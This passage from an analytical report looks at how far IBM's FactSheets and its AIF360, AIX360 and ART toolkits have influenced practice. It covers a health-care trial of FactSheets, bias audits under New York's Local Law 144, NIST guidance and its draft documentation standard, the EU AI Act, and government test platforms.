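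In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) describe a health-care AI organisation's three-month trial of the procedure. They interviewed six FactSheet writers and ten readers. The team worked on four models and finished FactSheets for two of them. One of these models helped investigators find relevant passages of insurance policy when looking into fraud and waste in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The other predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay.

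One data scientist tried to save time by skipping the first step and filling in a form based on an example from IBM's website. Much of the content did not suit the readers, and the team rewrote it. The finished template covered the model's purpose, its training data, and when users should stop relying on it. It also had fields for bias, explainability and robustness to attack, the subjects of IBM's three toolkits, but Piorkowski and colleagues do not report what software the team used to fill them in.

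The work did not take especially long. The two people interviewed about the Medicaid FactSheet spent 39 hours on it between them, and the three interviewed about the mortality FactSheet spent 33. Later teams reused the first template, which saved time even though the models were quite different.

The ten readers rated the FactSheets highly on seven qualities, including completeness, evidence and clarity. Nine preferred them to earlier documentation, and the tenth already knew the existing documents for the mortality model. Readers liked having one place to look instead of hunting through old files and arranging meetings, and one consultant copied a paragraph straight into a document for a client.

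Seven of the ten nevertheless said something was missing. A business analyst wanted to know what counted as a good score on the performance metrics. A reader responsible for regulation asked what the known risks were and what the team had done about them, and a researcher wanted definitions of bias and explainability. These are fairly basic things for a transparency document to lack, which suggests the high ratings partly reflected how poor the earlier documentation was.

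All three authors worked at IBM Research and had helped devise the procedure they were evaluating, so participants may have been polite about it. The paper calls the team independent but does not name the organisation or say whether it had ties to IBM. The readers of the team's FactSheets also belonged to the organisation, whereas Arnold and colleagues had intended FactSheets for outside customers deciding whether to trust a supplier.

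Still, this is better evidence than a download count. A working team adopted IBM's idea, adapted it to its needs and produced documents that colleagues used, and one member said it was "becoming a core part of what we're doing". That comes close to the third level of influence, which is building a tool into routine work. The interviews ended too early to show whether the practice lasted, and Piorkowski and colleagues report no case in which a FactSheet led anyone to change, reject or withdraw a model.

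### Audits

Auditors have more reason than most developers to measure bias, and AIF360 offers ready-made metrics for doing so. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest thing to a usage figure. It cites an earlier survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues of 152 audit practitioners, 62% of whom used existing tools "like AI Fairness 360, Scikit Fairness, or Parity". The share who used AIF360 itself could be anywhere below that. Only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

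Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. The interviewees often adapted existing tools or built their own. Auditors had many tools for evaluating systems but fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for changes. Outside auditors also struggled to get good data. For example, a journalist can't use AIF360 to check a bank's lending for bias without a record of which applicants the bank rejected.

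New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 shows that a legally required audit may need little software. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace decisions about hiring and promotion. HackerRank, which sells hiring tests, explains in an audit summary for one of its systems that an independent auditor must assess such a tool's disparate impact no more than a year before its use. The employer or employment agency must then publish a summary of the results.

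The main calculation is the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 120 men and 80 women, and 70 of the men and 30 of the women score above the median. The rates are 58.3% and 37.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.375 / 0.583 = 0.64.

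New York's ratio is nearly the same calculation as AIF360's disparate impact metric, except that it always uses the group with the highest rate as the reference, while an AIF360 user chooses which group to treat as privileged. A spreadsheet is enough to calculate either. Calculating the ratio doesn't involve explaining individual decisions or attacking the model, so an auditor has no reason to use AIX360 or ART for it.

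Published audit summaries are poor evidence of whether the toolkits were used. BABL AI, an auditing firm, said it examined Eightfold's candidate-matching system by inspecting documents and samples of test data, interviewing employees and observing some of the procedures in Eightfold's own bias testing. In an audit like this, the company does much of the measuring and the auditor checks it. If the company used AIF360, the auditor might see it and have no reason to mention it in the summary.

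Many other audits never become public. A bank's internal reviewers could run AIF360 every quarter, and its security team could run ART before every release, without leaving a trace outside the bank. Only the banks and their auditors can say whether this happens, and the New York law does not require them to name the software they use.

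## FactSheets and the toolkits in standards and policy documents

New York's law does not tell auditors which software to use, but government guidance often refers to particular tools and papers. NIST, for example, might cite the AIF360 paper to support a statement, recommend a form of documentation, or add an IBM paper to a reading list. A recommendation is the most likely of these to change what an organisation does, though NIST's guidance is voluntary.

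### NIST's report on AI bias

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) sets out NIST's preliminary guidance on finding and reducing bias. In a passage on datasets that represent some groups poorly, Schwartz and colleagues write that many studies and software libraries rebalance such data, and they cite the AIF360 paper as their only example. They do not advise anyone to use AIF360, and a notice at the front of the report states that naming a company or its materials does not imply NIST's endorsement.

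Schwartz and colleagues go on to argue that statistical methods are necessary but not sufficient, which is the report's main theme. They think that efforts against bias concentrate on data and algorithms and overlook human and institutional causes. AIF360 is the kind of remedy they consider vital but incomplete.

Other research by people at IBM contributes more to the report. Schwartz and colleagues cite five sources for techniques that detect bias in datasets and sometimes reduce it. One is a 2017 paper on data preprocessing by Flavio Calmon and three co-authors, and AIF360 also includes the paper's method. Another is Kamiran and Calders's paper on reweighing, the method in the loan example. NIST could draw on both papers without the toolkit.

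The report also cites a 2022 textbook by Kush Varshney, one of the researchers behind AIF360. It uses the book as a source for fairness metrics and for grouping mitigation methods by the stage at which they act, as AIF360 does. But the report also cites two academic surveys for these categories, so citing Varshney does not show that IBM's toolkit established them.

The most prominent use of an IBM researcher's work involves an argument about public trust rather than software. Bran Knowles and IBM's John Richards, who also helped devise the company's procedure for writing FactSheets, argued that the public does not need to trust individual AI systems if expert auditors can vouch for them. Schwartz and colleagues quote this argument and add that creating such an auditing authority requires standard practices, metrics and norms, which the AI RMF would help to provide. The argument thus became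 part of NIST's case for the framework, which NIST was already developing by then.

The report cites model cards and datasheets as documentation templates. Schwartz and colleagues describe them as tools for making AI systems easier to explain and interpret. They also note that some templates include a field for developers' contact details, which could encourage people to take more responsibility for their work. They do not mention FactSheets in either passage.

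The report also gives some companies a reason to avoid AIF360's mitigation algorithms. US law restricts disparate treatment, which broadly means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Schwartz and colleagues warn that most mitigation methods rely on demographic information, so they may carry higher risks in regulated fields. Reweighing is one such method because it weights each application partly by the applicant's group.

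The warning is not a court ruling, and the source it cites is a paper co-written by Patrick Hall, who also co-wrote the NIST report. But it describes an established alternative, which practitioners are more likely to use in consumer finance and employment disputes. They change a model's input variables or training settings and then check whether the results improve. The bank could still use AIF360's metrics for this check, though it might first have to estimate each applicant's group, which lenders often do from surnames and addresses.

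Regulated industries also had ways of testing for bias long before IBM released a toolkit. Schwartz and colleagues mention several standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test, which can show whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would usually produce. The bank approved 25 out of 50 people in one group and 15 out of 50 in the other. By this test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, or about 7% with a common correction for small samples. The gap is therefore borderline by the usual 5% standard, which can't be seen from the ratio of 0.60 alone.

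### The AI RMF Playbook

NIST's Playbook suggests actions and related readings for organisations that want to follow the AI RMF. One suggested action in *Measure*, the section on measuring risk, is to use existing industry best practices for documentation, with datasheets and model cards given as examples. The section also lists the datasheets paper as a transparency resource and the model cards paper as a reference. NIST does not offer FactSheets as an example there, so an organisation that carries out the action will probably start with datasheets or model cards.

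NIST lists an IBM paper, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, with six other references under the section's guidance on choosing risk metrics, but none of the suggested actions there mentions it. David Piorkowski, Michael Hind and John Richards, who evaluated FactSheets in the health-care trial, wrote the paper. The preprint dates from 11 January 2023, the same month NIST released the AI RMF, so it probably came too late to shape the framework.

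AIF360 can do some of the work that NIST suggests, such as evaluating a system separately by race, age, gender and other characteristics. But NIST does not name any software in that suggestion, so a company could follow it without using IBM's toolkit.

FactSheets predate model cards but were less widely adopted, probably because a model card requires less information. The team that trained a model can write its model card largely from its own knowledge, while a FactSheet for a service may need information from several teams and suppliers. Model cards also became established on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, which calls the page describing each model a model card.

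These references may change. NIST is updating the AI RMF and plans to update the Playbook after that.

### A documentation standard that leaves out services

Arnold and colleagues expected FactSheets to depend on common standards, and NIST is now trying to start one for AI documentation. Documentation is one of two subjects in a pilot project in which NIST writes a "zero draft", a detailed first version of a standard, and passes it to the private-sector committees that normally develop standards.

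NIST initially considered including whole AI systems in the project. In September 2025, its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) narrowed the scope to datasets and models. NIST acknowledged "substantial interest" in documentation for systems, but considered it "less thoroughly studied and implemented". Systems raise extra questions, such as how several models interact, and NIST left them for a future extension.

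Some respondents disagreed. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, urged NIST to give clearer guidance on documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) still kept the exclusion in NIST's first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, citing the "dearth of literature for standardization to build on" as one reason.

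If a bank buys a chatbot that combines a language model with a separate filter that blocks unsuitable replies, the draft's template covers only the language model, even though the bank's customers deal with both. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components and leave out others.

NIST found little to build on, even though FactSheets were designed for this kind of product. IBM's published evidence, including the health-care trial, is mostly about single models, and the original paper's examples for services were fictitious, so NIST had little evidence of how well FactSheets worked for services. Its judgement suggests that, eight years after IBM proposed FactSheets, they had not made this kind of documentation an established practice.

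The intended readers also differ, since NIST's draft covers documents for the public rather than for business customers. Amironesei and Dunietz note that documents for customers will usually be more thorough and that their recommendations may not suit such documents.

The draft shares many subjects with FactSheets. Its basic template for models has eight main fields, and the only required one must give enough information to identify the model. A more detailed default version, called a profile, recommends or requires more. The table shows how the draft handles some subjects that IBM's work covers.

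| Subject | Nearest field in NIST's default model profile | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use | Recommended |
| Performance | Evaluation metrics and results | Recommended |
| Differences between groups | Quantitative and qualitative analyses | Optional |
| Explanation | Explainability and interpretability | Optional |
| Resistance to attack | Robustness metrics and results | Optional |
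| History of the model | Lineage | Optional |

The topics covered by IBM's three toolkits are all optional in the profile, so a supplier could follow it without reporting a bias metric, an explanation method or a test against attacks. Even if the draft became a standard in its current form, it would create little direct demand for AIF360, AIX360 or ART.

Amironesei and Dunietz's advice on process also resembles IBM's procedure for writing FactSheets. They tell organisations to consider what readers need, seek their feedback and revise documents as a model changes. But this is ordinary advice for technical writers, so the similarity does not show that NIST took it from IBM.

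The references do not settle the question either, because the 2025 outline has no reference list and the bibliography in the 2026 draft is a placeholder until the final version. If the completed bibliography cites the FactSheets paper for a particular field or step, that will be better evidence of influence than any resemblance.

NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and planned a further revision, which it called "possibly final". It will then submit the document to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee proposes the project and its international counterpart accepts it, NIST will be one of many participants in the usual negotiations.

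### FactSheets as a product and the EU AI Act

IBM has also turned the idea into a commercial product, AI Factsheets, which is part of watsonx.governance, its software for tracking and managing AI models. AI Factsheets records information about a model during development and use, which reduces manual documentation. IBM evidently thought customers would pay for this help, but the product's existence is not evidence of how many use the feature or whether the records have affected their decisions.

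The European Union's AI Act comes closer than NIST's draft to the original idea, because its main documentation duties apply to whole systems. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must prepare technical documentation covering its purpose, data, testing and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk, so a European version of the lending model would probably need this documentation.

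The Act also requires the provider to sign a declaration of conformity, and Arnold and colleagues had modelled FactSheets on similar declarations by suppliers. But EU product law required technical files and declarations for goods such as machinery and toys long before 2018. European lawmakers could have extended that system to AI without knowing about FactSheets, which the Act does not mention.

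The law has more clearly influenced IBM's product, watsonx.governance, which IBM markets partly as a way for companies to prepare for the Act. A company that buys it for this purpose may end up with IBM's version of a FactSheet, but mainly because the law requires documentation.

### Government test software

A public body's use of IBM's code in its own software is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, because the body has chosen to rely on the code. NIST has done this with Dioptra, its platform for testing AI models. Dioptra's example experiments use ART, as IBM intended, to create attacked inputs, and then measure how much a model's accuracy falls.

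Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a framework and toolkit for testing AI systems, in 2022. It built the toolkit partly from open-source libraries, including ART for robustness and both AIF360 and Fairlearn for fairness. For explanations it chose SHAP, a widely used method from outside IBM, which is consistent with the low download figures for AIX360.

Both cases are third-level influence, since the organisations built IBM's libraries into their own systems. They also support the view that IBM's packaging was useful, even to government teams. Neither case shows that a company withheld or changed a model after a test, and AI Verify is voluntary. AI Verify also uses Fairlearn alongside AIF360, which suggests that Singapore would have had a fairness library without IBM.

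A catalogue entry is much weaker evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, lists AIF360 in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry may help people find the toolkit, but it does not mean the OECD has tested the software or that any member government uses it.

IBM can also influence standards by participating in their development, since companies can comment on NIST's drafts and send staff to standards committees. In 2023 IBM became one of the founding premier members of the AI Verify Foundation, which guides the development of Singapore's toolkit. IBM joined a year after the toolkit's launch, so its membership does not explain why Singapore chose IBM's libraries, but it does give IBM a say in their future use. A large technology company could have obtained such a role without releasing any toolkits.
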